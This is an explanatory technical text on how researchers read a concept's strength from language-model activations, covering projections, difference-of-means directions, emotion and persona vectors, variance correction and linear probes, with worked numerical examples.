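# Measuring how strongly a concept is present in a language model's activations

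## What it means to read a concept's strength from activations

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that some combinations of these numbers rise and fall with recognisable properties of the text, such as how cheerful, formal or toxic it is. Measuring how strongly a concept is present in a model's activations means reducing them to a single number, which should be high where there is a lot of the concept and low where there is little or none.

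Researchers measure a concept's strength for different reasons. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, used it to judge whether sentences from company reports concern the environment, social matters or corporate governance. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used it to study Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by tracking the model's internal representations of 171 emotion concepts, such as "calm" and "desperate". Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, suggest that measuring the strength of gender could expose bias while a model screens job applications. The arithmetic is easy and much the same in all these cases, but the result is hard to interpret.

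### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It then looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the word "cat" becomes token 1777. The model then replaces each token number with a vector, a list of numbers such as [0.41, …, 0.97], whose values it learned in training.

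This vector passes through a stack of layers. According to Hazenoot and colleagues, the vectors typically have several thousand entries, and some models have 30 layers or fewer while others have 80 or more. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from other tokens, and a further computation transforms the result. The layer then adds its output to the vector it received, so the vector is a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into a probability for every token that might come next.

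An activation here is the residual stream for one token after one layer. A message of 20 tokens in a model with 40 layers yields 800 activations, each thousands of numbers long. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so an activation can reflect earlier tokens but not later ones. In "I was worried about nothing", the activation at "worried" is not affected by "nothing".

### Projection onto a direction

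Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that activations had only two entries, and that someone had already found a vector that stands for worry, v = (0.6, 0.8). Such a vector is a concept direction. Its length is 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. To score an activation h = (3, 4), multiply the matching entries and add the products:

h · v = 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5

This operation is the dot product, and when v has length 1 it gives the projection of h onto v. An activation of (2, 1) from a calmer text would score 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. We can draw the activation as an arrow from the origin and drop a perpendicular from its tip to the line through v. The score is the distance from the origin to the point where the perpendicular lands, with a minus sign if that point is on the opposite side of the origin from v.

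The score doesn't depend on the part of the activation at right angles to v. For example, the activations (2, 1) and (0, 2.5) both score 2, though they may come from texts with nothing else in common.

Some researchers also divide by the length of the activation, which gives the cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1. Hazenoot and colleagues score one of their two kinds of direction this way. Dividing removes the activation's length, so cosine similarity can hide a concept's strength if the strength lies in that length. For example, (2, 1) and (4, 2) have dot products of 2 and 4 but the same cosine, 0.89.

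### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. That space has several thousand dimensions, and a given direction in it may not mean anything. The idea grew out of older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", and it has since become a standard premise. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

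Karlekar and colleagues write the hypothesis as an equation:

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here b is the same for every input, each v is a direction of length 1 for one concept, and each α is the amount of that concept in the activation. If the directions are exactly perpendicular, projecting h − b onto v₁ gives exactly α₁. In practice they are only nearly perpendicular, so each other concept changes the score by its own α times the dot product of its direction with v₁. If v₁ is the direction for worry and its dot product with the direction for anger is 0.2, a text with an α of 10 for anger gains 2 points of "worry" from its anger alone, which is as much as the calmer text above scored in total.

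The strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as linear directions, has counterexamples, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak version, that models represent some features this way, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question is not one of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers could tell from the model's activations whether a stone was black or white only 62 to 75% of the time. Changing only the definition of the feature, to whether the stone was "mine" or "yours", raised accuracy to 99%. Anyone measuring worry has to make a similar choice, for instance between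 the writer's worry and that of a person the text describes.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish whether a feature is linearly readable from whether the model uses it. A classifier may recover a property that the later layers don't use. To show that the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the output changes accordingly.

Being able to read a concept from activations is not enough, on its own, to measure its strength. That requires a further part of the hypothesis, which Chris Olah set out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). In Olah's account, a linear representation has two properties. "Composition as addition" means that the model represents several features together by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that a stronger feature has a larger magnitude along its direction. Olah pictures each meaning as a ray from zero, where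 moving outwards changes how much of the feature there is and turning away changes what the feature is.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes Olah's full statement, which says that magnitude represents the intensity of a feature, "or perhaps the model's confidence in its presence". Olah's example of intensity is a text that is probably about Monday but refers to it ambiguously, so its activation has a smaller component along the Monday direction. This example illustrates confidence instead, because a reader can be unsure whether a text refers to Monday, but no text is slightly about Monday in the way that a message is slightly worried. The statement therefore leaves open whether a long projection indicates intensity or confidence. Olah did not present it as settled, and expressed doubt that any of the definitions would last.

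Researchers also disagree about how closely magnitude must track a concept's strength. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) requires intensity to scale linearly, so that equal steps in the concept produce equal steps in the score. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) requires only a monotonic relation, in which more of the concept never means a lower score. A score of 4 would then indicate more worry than a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as much. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also takes the monotonic view, but cautions that the effect may level off beyond some magnitude and that magnitude may mean something else altogether for categories without an order, such as languages or animals. Hewitt, who experimented with adding directions to activations while a model runs, advises against relying on scaling to represent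 intensity at all.

### Presence, probability and degree

A readout is the whole procedure that turns a text into a reported number. Researchers can make three different, easily confused claims about that number. The first is that it shows presence, or whether the text contains the concept. The second is that it gives a probability, so that nine in ten texts scored at 90% contain the concept. The third is that it measures degree, or how much of the concept the text contains. The invented messages below show how these claims differ.

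| Message | Is the writer worried? | Probability of worry | Degree of worry, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The parcel came on Tuesday." | No | 1% | 0 |
| "I'm a bit worried the parcel will be late." | Yes | 99% | 2 |
| "I'm so worried about the scan that I haven't slept in three days." | Yes | 99% | 9 |
| "Well, that's my life over, then." | Unclear | 50% | 9 if sincere, 0 if a joke |

Suppose a readout gives the message about Tuesday a score of 0.3 and both of the openly worried messages a score of 4.1. A cutoff at 2 sorts all three correctly, and if it did the same for a million messages, the readout would be a perfect detector. We could even calibrate it by fitting a map from its scores to probabilities, and the 99% it assigned to both the parcel and scan messages would be correct. But its scores still wouldn't show which of the two writers is in a worse state. The severe message could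 even score lower than the mild one, at 3.6 for example, without making detection less accurate.

More training data with yes-or-no labels may not help. The parcel and the scan are both labeled "yes", so a direction that treats them alike fits the labels as well as one that ranks them. Intensity as scaling gives some reason to hope that a direction fitted to such labels will still rank them correctly, but that needs separate evidence. Hazenoot and colleagues have only yes-or-no labels, so they leave the validation of degree to future work.

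The confusion is hard to notice because certainty and strength tend to go together. In *Emotion Ratings*, Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021) had three people judge whether each of 700 English sentences was emotional. The raters also scored, from 1 to 3, how strong the emotion was and how confident they were that there was one. On the 304 sentences that all three called emotional, the rank correlation between strength and confidence was 0.50, 0.58 and 0.64 for the three raters. None of them gave a sentence the highest strength with the lowest confidence, but they were fully confident that a remark about someone's "interesting life" was emotional and rated the emotion as weak.

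The evidence is limited, since it comes from three raters who used coarse scales and judged emotion in general rather than one emotion. But it suggests that a score that tracked only confidence would still correlate fairly well with intensity on ordinary text. Troiano and colleagues ask whether classifiers built to predict emotional intensity are really predicting confidence, and the same doubt applies to a projection. Mild but unmistakable texts, like the one about the late parcel, can help distinguish the two, because a score that tracks confidence should be high on them and a score that tracks intensity should be low.

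### Four statistics for judging a score

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of two common statistics for how well a score separates texts with the concept from texts without it. The curve plots the share of concept texts correctly flagged against the share of other texts wrongly flagged, at every possible cutoff. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three calm messages score 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, and three worried ones score 0.9, 2.0 and 4.0, the worried message scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC for worry is 8/9, or about 0.89.

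Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. For the six messages, the averages are 0.6 and 2.3 and the pooled standard deviation is about 1.16, so d is about 1.5. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a d of 2 to 0.92. AUROC stops at 1 once the groups no longer overlap, but d keeps growing as they move apart. Researchers often call d values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) warns that these benchmarks are arbitrary.

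Testing degree takes texts with graded ratings and a correlation between ratings and scores. With x for the ratings, y for the scores and a bar for an average, Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 only when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever both variables put the points in the same order, even if the steps between them are uneven. The two can differ a lot. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, an article on medical measurement, shows a perfectly monotonic relation with a Pearson correlation of only 0.78. Pearson's is therefore the natural way to test the claim that intensity scales linearly, and Spearman's the weaker claim that it scales monotonically.

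A Pearson or Spearman correlation between scores and ratings can mislead if the test set mixes texts with and without the concept. Suppose five messages with no worry are rated 0 and score 0, while five with worry are rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 but all score 4. The score separates worried messages from the rest but cannot rank the worried ones. Over all ten messages, its Pearson correlation with the ratings is still 0.83 and its Spearman correlation 0.93. A high correlation is evidence that the score measures degree only if the score also correlates strongly with the ratings among the texts that have the concept.

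Researchers first collect texts with and without the concept, run them through the model, and record the activations at a chosen layer and chosen token positions. They subtract one group's average activation from the other's to get a direction, which a trained classifier may refine. To score a new text, they project its activations onto that direction and combine the projections into one number. They score ordinary texts to set the scale's zero and unit, and if they want a probability or a graded rating, they calibrate the score against labelled examples. Finally, they test the readout on texts they didn't use to build it.

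## Computing a concept direction from the difference of two averages

Subtracting the average activation on texts without worry from the average on texts with worry gives a direction for worry. This direction also includes every other average difference between the two groups, so what it represents depends mostly on the choice of texts.

### Choosing the texts

One approach is to write matched pairs. "I'm worried about the parcel" and "I'm relaxed about the parcel" have the same subject, length and grammar, and differ only in the feeling and the word for it. A single pair is still ambiguous. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and rank in a pack of cards. Using many pairs reduces the ambiguity, because only the intended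 difference should recur in all of them. Some concepts can't be expressed by swapping one word. For truthfulness, Nguyen and Leng used six questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer.

More closely matched pairs don't always give a better direction. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents whether a program is correct. In their ordinary pairs, the faulty program was a language model's own failed attempt, so it also differed from the correct one in structure and variable names. For the controlled pairs, they made one small edit to a correct program, such as changing a + b to a − b, and kept the result only if it failed its tests. On one benchmark, the direction from controlled pairs separated other controlled pairs very accurately, but that accuracy didn't carry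 over to picking the correct program from a set of candidates. Edited faults may not resemble the faults that models make. A direction for worry could fail similarly if it came only from sentences with and without the word "worried", since many worried people never use the word.

Another approach is to have the model answer the same questions under two opposed system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built directions this way in *Don't Ask*, a study of how models rate their own states. Eight models answered 20 to 24 neutral questions, such as "What is photosynthesis, in simple terms?", once when prompted to be sad and once when prompted to be happy. The other pairs were bored and interested, distracted and focused, and impulsive and planning.

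Opposed prompts use the same questions, but the answers can differ in ways other than the intended concept. The sad prompt rules out exclamation marks, and the bored prompt calls for minimal responses while the interested one calls for elaboration, so the direction may also reflect punctuation and length. The instruction also stays in the context while the model writes, and attention can carry information from it to every token of the answer, so the direction might partly represent having been told to be happy. Martorell and Bianchi tested this by telling models to answer in the happiest way possible, or the equivalent for the other concepts, and then deleting the instruction before scoring the answer. Answers written under the instruction for the higher end of the scale still scored higher in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was significant in 31.

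Sofroniew and colleagues instead used stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about characters feeling a given emotion. The stories for every emotion used the same list of topics, so "A tenant receives an eviction notice" was a topic for both "calm" and "desperate". Stories can show an emotion through events, thoughts and speech, which makes the direction less dependent on any one word or type of sentence. But the stories for different emotions share only their topics. A calm tenant and a desperate one will do different things after reading the notice, and those actions affect the averages too. Because the model wrote the stories, they also reflect how it portrays desperate people.

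The format of the prompts can change the direction even when the concept stays the same. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of prompt for eliciting the same behaviours. Each type gave a distinct direction, but the directions worked about equally well for steering (adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs). Directions that steer equally well may still give different scores, so two readouts labelled "worry" may rank the same messages differently.

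### Subtracting one average from the other

Each text first has to yield a single activation, for example the average over its tokens at one layer. The direction is then

v = mean(with) − mean(without)

Suppose two worried texts have activations (5, 3) and (3, 5), and two texts that are not worried have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 4) and (1, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives v = (3, 2). Dividing v by its length, √13, gives a direction of length 1, about (0.83, 0.55).

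When the texts come in matched pairs, researchers can also subtract within each pair and average the differences, which gives exactly the same v. Matching the texts helps because whatever the two texts in a pair share tends to cancel.

The equation for the linear representation hypothesis, h = b + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ, shows what else ends up in v. The constant b cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

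v = Δα₁v₁ + Δα₂v₂ + … + Δαₖvₖ

where each Δα is the difference between the two groups' average amounts of one concept. Suppose the worried texts contain 8 more units of worry on average, but also 3 more units of first-person writing, and that these two directions are perpendicular. Then v is 8 parts worry to 3 parts first person. A cheerful diary entry with no worry and 10 units of first-person writing scores 3 × 10 / √73, or about 3.5. A third-person text with 8 units of worry scores about 7.5. The second text still scores higher, but nearly half of its score is available to anyone who writes "I" often enough.

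The direction's meaning also depends on the comparison group. Subtracting the average for calm texts from the average for worried texts gives a direction from calm to worried, and a neutral text such as a bus timetable probably falls somewhere in the middle. Subtracting the average for neutral texts instead gives a direction from no particular feeling to worry. Ordinary text can also serve as the comparison. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) first subtracts the average activation of about 3,900 varied documents from every activation, so the average of the concept texts is already a difference of two averages without a separate comparison group.

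When researchers want directions for many concepts at once, they can compare each concept with all of them. If m₁ to mₖ are the average activations for K concepts, the direction for concept c is

v_c = m_c − (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ) / K

The overall average includes concept c itself, but this affects only the length of v_c. With 171 concepts, v_c is 170/171 times the difference between m_c and the average of the other 170.

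Subtracting the average activation across several related concepts, rather than the average for neutral text, removes whatever the concepts have in common. Suppose stories about worry, anger and sadness have average activations of (7, 4), (7, 1) and (7, 1), while neutral texts average (1, 1). Subtracting the neutral average from the worry average gives a worry direction of (6, 3). Most of its length comes from the first entry, which is equally high for all three emotions and might represent distress, or just that the text is a story. Subtracting the average of the three emotions, (7, 2), instead gives a worry direction of (0, 2).

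However, the resulting scores are relative. The K vectors add up to zero, so an activation's dot products with them also add up to zero, and no text can score high on every emotion. The scores also depend on the list of concepts, since adding twenty more words for fear would shift the average and so change the vector for joy.

### The emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues applied the many-concept formula to 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories of about a paragraph on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. They prompted it for diverse, unconnected stories in which a character feels the emotion. They then read ten randomly chosen stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the intended emotion was present.

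They then ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer. Within each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, because they expected the emotion to be apparent by then. An opening such as "Maria picked up the letter from the mat" could come from a story about almost any emotion, so including it would dilute the average. They averaged the 1,200 story averages for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions.

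The vectors from this subtraction sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so Sofroniew and colleagues added a correction based on principal components. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. They computed the components of a set of emotionally neutral transcripts and took as many of the top ones as they needed to explain 50% of the variance. They then removed those components from each emotion vector. For components u₁ to uₙ, each of length 1, the corrected vector is

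v′ = v − (v · u₁)u₁ − … − (v · uₙ)uₙ

For example, if neutral text varied mostly along (1, 0), removing that direction would change a vector of (3, 4) to (0, 4). The first entry of an activation would then have no effect on the score.

The idea is that emotion can't explain much of the variation among texts that have none, so a vector that points partly along that variation includes something other than emotion. Balasubramanian and Feizi do something similar in a tool that searches for texts with similar activations. They project out the top components of their stored activations because those components contain generic variation that makes unrelated texts look alike. But projecting out components is only safe if the concept is absent from the texts that supply them. Neutral transcripts contain little fear, but they can differ a lot in formality, so the same correction could remove much of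 a formality vector.

In this case the correction had a modest effect. It made the scores fluctuate less from one token to the next, but the main findings also held without it. Across the tokens of the training stories, scores were generally highest where a story expressed or implied an emotion, though Sofroniew and colleagues still expect some confounds from the stories to remain.

Each story prompt names an emotion but not its strength, so the stories have no labels for degree. If a vector ranks mild and severe cases correctly, it does so without any examples of the difference. The list also includes emotions that differ in strength, such as "uneasy", "worried", "panicked" and "terrified", each with its own vector. As a person's fear grows, the score for "worried" might level off or fall while the score for "terrified" rises. Sofroniew and colleagues also tried their vectors on prompts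 that become steadily more alarming, which tests degree more directly than anything in the construction.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) removes unwanted variation without a separate set of neutral texts. Its method also starts with a concept's average minus the mean across all concepts. It then measures how widely each concept's texts spread around that overall mean in every direction, and subtracts a multiple of the other concepts' average spread from the target concept's spread. Finally, it projects this difference between averages onto the directions where the remaining spread is largest, which in effect discards the parts of the vector along which the other concepts vary more than the target does.

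They tested this on ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, by drawing about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics. The uncorrected vector then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so it pointed mostly at the topic. After projection, the similarity was 0.071. When they steered a model with the uncorrected vector, the benchmark score, on a scale of 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 with balanced topics to 0.306 with skewed ones. The projected vector scored 0.543 on the skewed examples, close to the 0.583 they got by deleting the known topic direction. The cosines are more relevant to measurement, because the benchmark score also depends on the fluency and relevance of the steered text.

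### The persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to represent character traits. Their method collects texts automatically and, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a version of this procedure for 240 traits, such as "playful" and "acerbic". For each trait, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a one-sentence description of how an AI assistant with the trait communicates, a rubric for rating answers, and five pairs of instructions. Each pair had a positive instruction to bring out the trait and a negative one to do the reverse. The model under study then answered questions from a pool of 240 under these instructions. The questions covered opinions, ethics, technical explanations, autobiographical reflection and everyday advice, so that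 no one subject would dominate the activations. A second model rated each answer. The researchers discarded refusals, positive answers that scored below 50 and negative answers that scored above 50. They then subtracted the average activation of the remaining negative answers from that of the remaining positive answers, separately at every layer.

The answers are rated because a model doesn't always follow its instructions. If a model told to be acerbic stays polite, its answer would pull the positive average towards the negative one. The filter varies between papers. *Persona Matters* (2026) used 20 questions per trait and required scores of at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence, which keeps garbled answers out of the averages. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also screened the traits, keeping a trait only if enough pairs of prompts produced a difference of at least 50 points.

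Averaging methods also vary. *Neural Transparency* (2025) built persona vectors for the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 400 answers. It averaged over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers, which gives every answer equal weight. Averaging all the tokens together would give a 300-token answer ten times the weight of a 30-token one. If the acerbic answers were usually short, the few long ones would then dominate the average for acerbic answers.

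The filter discards information that would be useful for measuring degree. The judge rates answers from 0 to 100, but once an answer passes the threshold, a rating of 55 counts as much as a rating of 95. The vector therefore comes from yes-or-no labels, even though graded ones were available. Researchers could use the discarded ratings to check whether the scores rise as the trait gets stronger among the answers that passed.

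The negative prompts also differ, which affects what the vector measures. *Persona Matters* uses prompts that elicit the opposite of the trait, whereas *The Assistant Axis* uses prompts that suppress it. For "acerbic", the opposite might be gushing warmth, while an answer with the trait suppressed might just be plain. A vector built with opposites would then partly measure warmth.

*PERSONA* (2026) tested how much steering results depend on which model writes the prompts. It compared several prompt-writing models, but always extracted the vectors from LLaMA-3-8B and applied them to that same model. Larger prompt-writing models gave slightly better results on a personality benchmark, but the method worked with models of different families and sizes. This suggests that steering doesn't depend heavily on the choice of prompt-writing model, but it doesn't establish that vectors made with different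 ones would give the same scores to the same texts.

Persona vectors and emotion vectors can also differ in whose trait or feeling they represent. The persona method uses answers the model gives as an assistant with the trait, while the emotion method uses stories in which a character has the feeling. A persona vector for "anxious" and an emotion vector for "anxious" may therefore point in different directions, even in the same model.

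### When a few coordinates dominate

A coordinate is one entry in the list of numbers that makes up an activation. Some coordinates vary far more than others and can dominate a difference of means even if they are unrelated to the concept.

Suppose a coordinate unrelated to happiness has a standard deviation of 600 across answers, and a researcher averages 24 happy and 24 sad answers. By chance, the two averages will typically differ in that coordinate by about 600 × √(2/24), or 173. If the real effect of happiness is a difference of 2 in each of a hundred other coordinates, its length is √100 × 2 = 20. The computed direction would therefore point mostly along the irrelevant coordinate, and the scores of new texts would depend mostly on that coordinate.

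Martorell and Bianchi ran into this problem with Google's Gemma 3 models, which concentrate a large share of their variance in a single coordinate. With the plain difference of means, the separation between texts from opposite ends of a scale, such as happy and sad, collapsed over ranges of layers. In some ranges it reversed, so that texts from the low end scored higher.

Such outliers, known as massive activations, occur in many language models and seem hard to prevent by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether they arise because the residual stream has to serve several purposes at once. It gave small models, with 160 million and 290 million parameters, a separate protected channel for their answers. The outlier reappeared inside the new channel, in a fixed coordinate at the first token. Pushing the channel to be sparse, with few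 active entries, made the outlier larger.

Martorell and Bianchi's remedy is to divide each coordinate of the mean difference by its variance within the groups:

w_j = (mean_j(with) − mean_j(without)) / variance_j

Here the variance is the average of the two groups' variances in coordinate j. They then rescale w to length 1.

Suppose, for example, that activations have two coordinates, which vary independently within each group. The mean difference is (2, 6) and the within-group variances are 1 and 36, so the standard deviations are 1 and 6. The second coordinate has the larger mean difference, but on its own it separates the groups less well than the first. Its Cohen's d is 6/6 = 1, and the first coordinate's is 2/1 = 2.

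For any direction w, the difference between the groups' average scores is w · (2, 6), and the variance of the scores within a group is w₁² × 1 + w₂² × 36. The raw direction is (2, 6) itself, which gives

difference = 2 × 2 + 6 × 6 = 40

variance = 4 × 1 + 36 × 36 = 1,300

d = 40 / √1,300 ≈ 1.11

The raw direction therefore does much worse than the first coordinate alone, because it gives the noisy coordinate three times as much weight. Dividing by the variances gives w = (2/1, 6/36) = (2, 1/6), and then

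difference = 2 × 2 + (1/6) × 6 = 5

variance = 4 × 1 + (1/36) × 36 = 5

d = 5 / √5 ≈ 2.24

The corrected direction has a higher d than either coordinate alone. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the variance would give w = (2, 1) and a d of only 1.58. The variance is the right divisor because the mean difference and the activation being scored must each be divided by the standard deviation to put them in standard units.

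When the coordinates are independent, this is the direction that linear discriminant analysis gives. As *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) sets out, linear discriminant analysis looks for the direction with the largest ratio of variation between the groups to variation within them. Its solution is

w = Σ⁻¹ (mean(with) − mean(without))

where Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, a table with the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair. If all coordinates have the same variance and none are correlated, w points the same way as the raw mean difference. Otherwise the two can diverge.

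Dividing by variances uses only the diagonal of this table, so it ignores correlations between coordinates. Suppose the mean difference is (2, 0), both variances are 1, and the coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. Dividing by the variances leaves (2, 0), with a d of 2. The full formula gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), with a d of 3.33. The second coordinate doesn't differ between the groups, but it shares noise with the first, so subtracting some of it makes the score less noisy.

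However, the full formula is often impractical. For activations with 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct values. With 48 answers, as in the larger of Martorell and Bianchi's training sets, the estimated matrix can't be inverted without an extra assumption. Dividing by variances requires only 4,096 values, one for each coordinate.

Variance correction improves the separation needed for detection, but it may make it harder to measure degree. Suppose the second coordinate in the worked example varies so much because it rises with how worried the writer is, while the first is about the same for all worried texts. The correction would then give most of the weight to the first coordinate, which barely differs between mild and severe worry. Noise and differences in degree both appear as variation within a group, so the formula reduces the weight of both. Xenos and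 colleagues' method instead keeps directions along which the target's own texts vary. That could preserve differences in degree, but it could just as easily preserve other differences among those texts.

### Principal components and the case for the mean

Some researchers take the first principal component of the activation differences between paired texts instead of averaging them. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the trade-off. The first component isolates the concept if the concept causes most of the variation among the pair differences, but if length or formatting causes more, the component captures that and loses the concept. The mean difference never loses the concept in this way, but it includes every other property that differs systematically between the groups.

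Principal components also depend on the order of subtraction within each pair. The usual calculation starts by subtracting the mean of the differences, and if every difference is "with" minus "without", that mean is the vector researchers want. Suppose two pairs have differences of (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their mean is (4, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component is (0, 1), at right angles to the mean difference. Reversing the second pair changes its difference to (−4, 1). The mean is then (0, 1), and subtracting it leaves (4, 0) and (−4, 0), so the first component is (1, 0), the direction researchers want. Mixing the order of subtraction across pairs therefore avoids the problem, but researchers still need labelled examples to decide whether the component or its opposite represents the concept.

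Ribeiro and colleagues varied the method of computing the direction, the wording of the prompt and the tokens from which they took activations, using four models and two benchmarks. Of these choices, only the mean difference came out ahead on both. On BigCodeBench, the best combination used the mean difference and chose the correct program from four candidates 71 to 77% of the time, depending on the model. An earlier set-up based on principal components was correct 40 to 43% of the time, although it also differed in the prompt and the tokens.

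Nguyen and Leng offer a statistical reason for this kind of result. They scale each pair difference to length 1, so that only its direction remains, and call the results x₁ to xₙ. They assume that these directions scatter around the true concept direction μ according to a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. The probability density of a direction x is

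f(x) = c · exp(κ μ · x)

where κ describes how tightly the directions cluster and c is a constant that depends on κ. The best estimate of μ, in the sense of maximum likelihood, is the one that makes the observed directions most probable. Multiplying their densities gives an expression that grows with μ · (x₁ + … + xₙ). Since μ must have length 1, the expression is largest when μ points the same way as the sum. The best estimate is therefore the sum of the scaled differences, divided by its length.

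This differs slightly from the ordinary mean difference, which gives longer pair differences more weight. The two coincide if all the differences have the same length, and Nguyen and Leng found them close in practice when they compared them in Llama 2 models for truthfulness and for utility (which of two situations is better for the person in it). The two directions agreed much more closely with each other than with the first principal component, especially in the middle and later layers, even with only six pairs. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models can pick true answers over tempting false ones, Nguyen and Leng's direction averaged 62.3% across three models, against 60.7% for principal components.

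Averaging is a good way to find the centre of the pair differences, but treating that centre as the concept assumes that the pairs share no other difference. If the worried message in every pair is also the longer one, collecting more pairs only gives a more precise estimate of worry and length combined.

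## Refining the direction with a trained probe

A probe is a small model trained to predict a text's label from its activation. If the probe is linear, its weights also form a direction, which training adjusts to separate the two groups of training texts well. By contrast, a difference of means gives every text the same weight and is computed without measuring how well the resulting scores separate the groups.

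### Logistic regression

A logistic probe has one weight for each entry of the activation, collected in a vector w, and one extra number b, the intercept. It turns an activation h into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The sum w · h + b is called the logit. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 gives 88%, and a logit of −2 gives 12%.

The loss for one text is −log p if the text has the concept and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't. A worried message costs 0.11 if the probe gives it a 90% probability of worry, and 2.3 if the probe gives it 10%. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

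average loss + (λ/2) × |w|²

The second term is a penalty on long weight vectors, and λ sets its strength.

At the minimum, w points in the same direction as

weighted mean(with) − weighted mean(without)

where each text's weight is the probe's error on it, the gap between the predicted probability and the true label of 0 or 1. So a logistic probe still subtracts one average from another, but the averages favour hard cases. A worried message with a predicted probability of 60% has a weight of 0.4, and one with 99% has a weight of 0.01, so the first counts forty times as much. If the penalty is very strong, w shrinks towards zero and the probe predicts nearly the same probability for every text. The weights within each group are then equal, which brings back the plain difference of means.

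Giving hard cases more weight helps detection, because a cutoff is likely to misclassify those texts. It helps less with measuring degree. A message from someone who has been too worried to sleep for three days soon gets a probability near 100% and then has almost no weight in the average, so the direction depends mainly on what distinguishes faint worry from none.

### Ridge probes and correlated coordinates

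A ridge probe codes the labels as +1 and −1 and fits w · h + b to them directly. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ|w|², which has an exact solution:

w ∝ (Σ + kI)⁻¹ (mean(with) − mean(without))

Here Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix, k is λ divided by the number of texts, and ∝ means "points the same way as". With no penalty, the formula gives the direction used in linear discriminant analysis. The penalty adds k to the variance of every coordinate, which makes the matrix invertible even when there are fewer texts than coordinates. As k grows, the direction approaches the difference of means.

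In the earlier example of correlated coordinates, the mean difference was (2, 0), both variances were 1 and the correlation was 0.8. With penalty k, the ridge direction is proportional to (1 + k, −0.8). Its Cohen's d is 3.33 with k = 0, 2.77 with k = 1 and 2.13 with k = 9. As k grows, d approaches 2, the value for the plain difference of means. In practice, researchers have to estimate the correlation from limited data, so the smallest penalty isn't necessarily the best one for new texts.

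The same example shows that the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves activations. Worry changes only the first coordinate, but the probe gives the second a negative weight to cancel noise. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls the reading direction a filter and the difference of means a pattern, and describes a family of directions between them with a single parameter. Varying the ridge penalty produces one such family. Steering a model by adding the filter would lower the second coordinate, which worry does not change.

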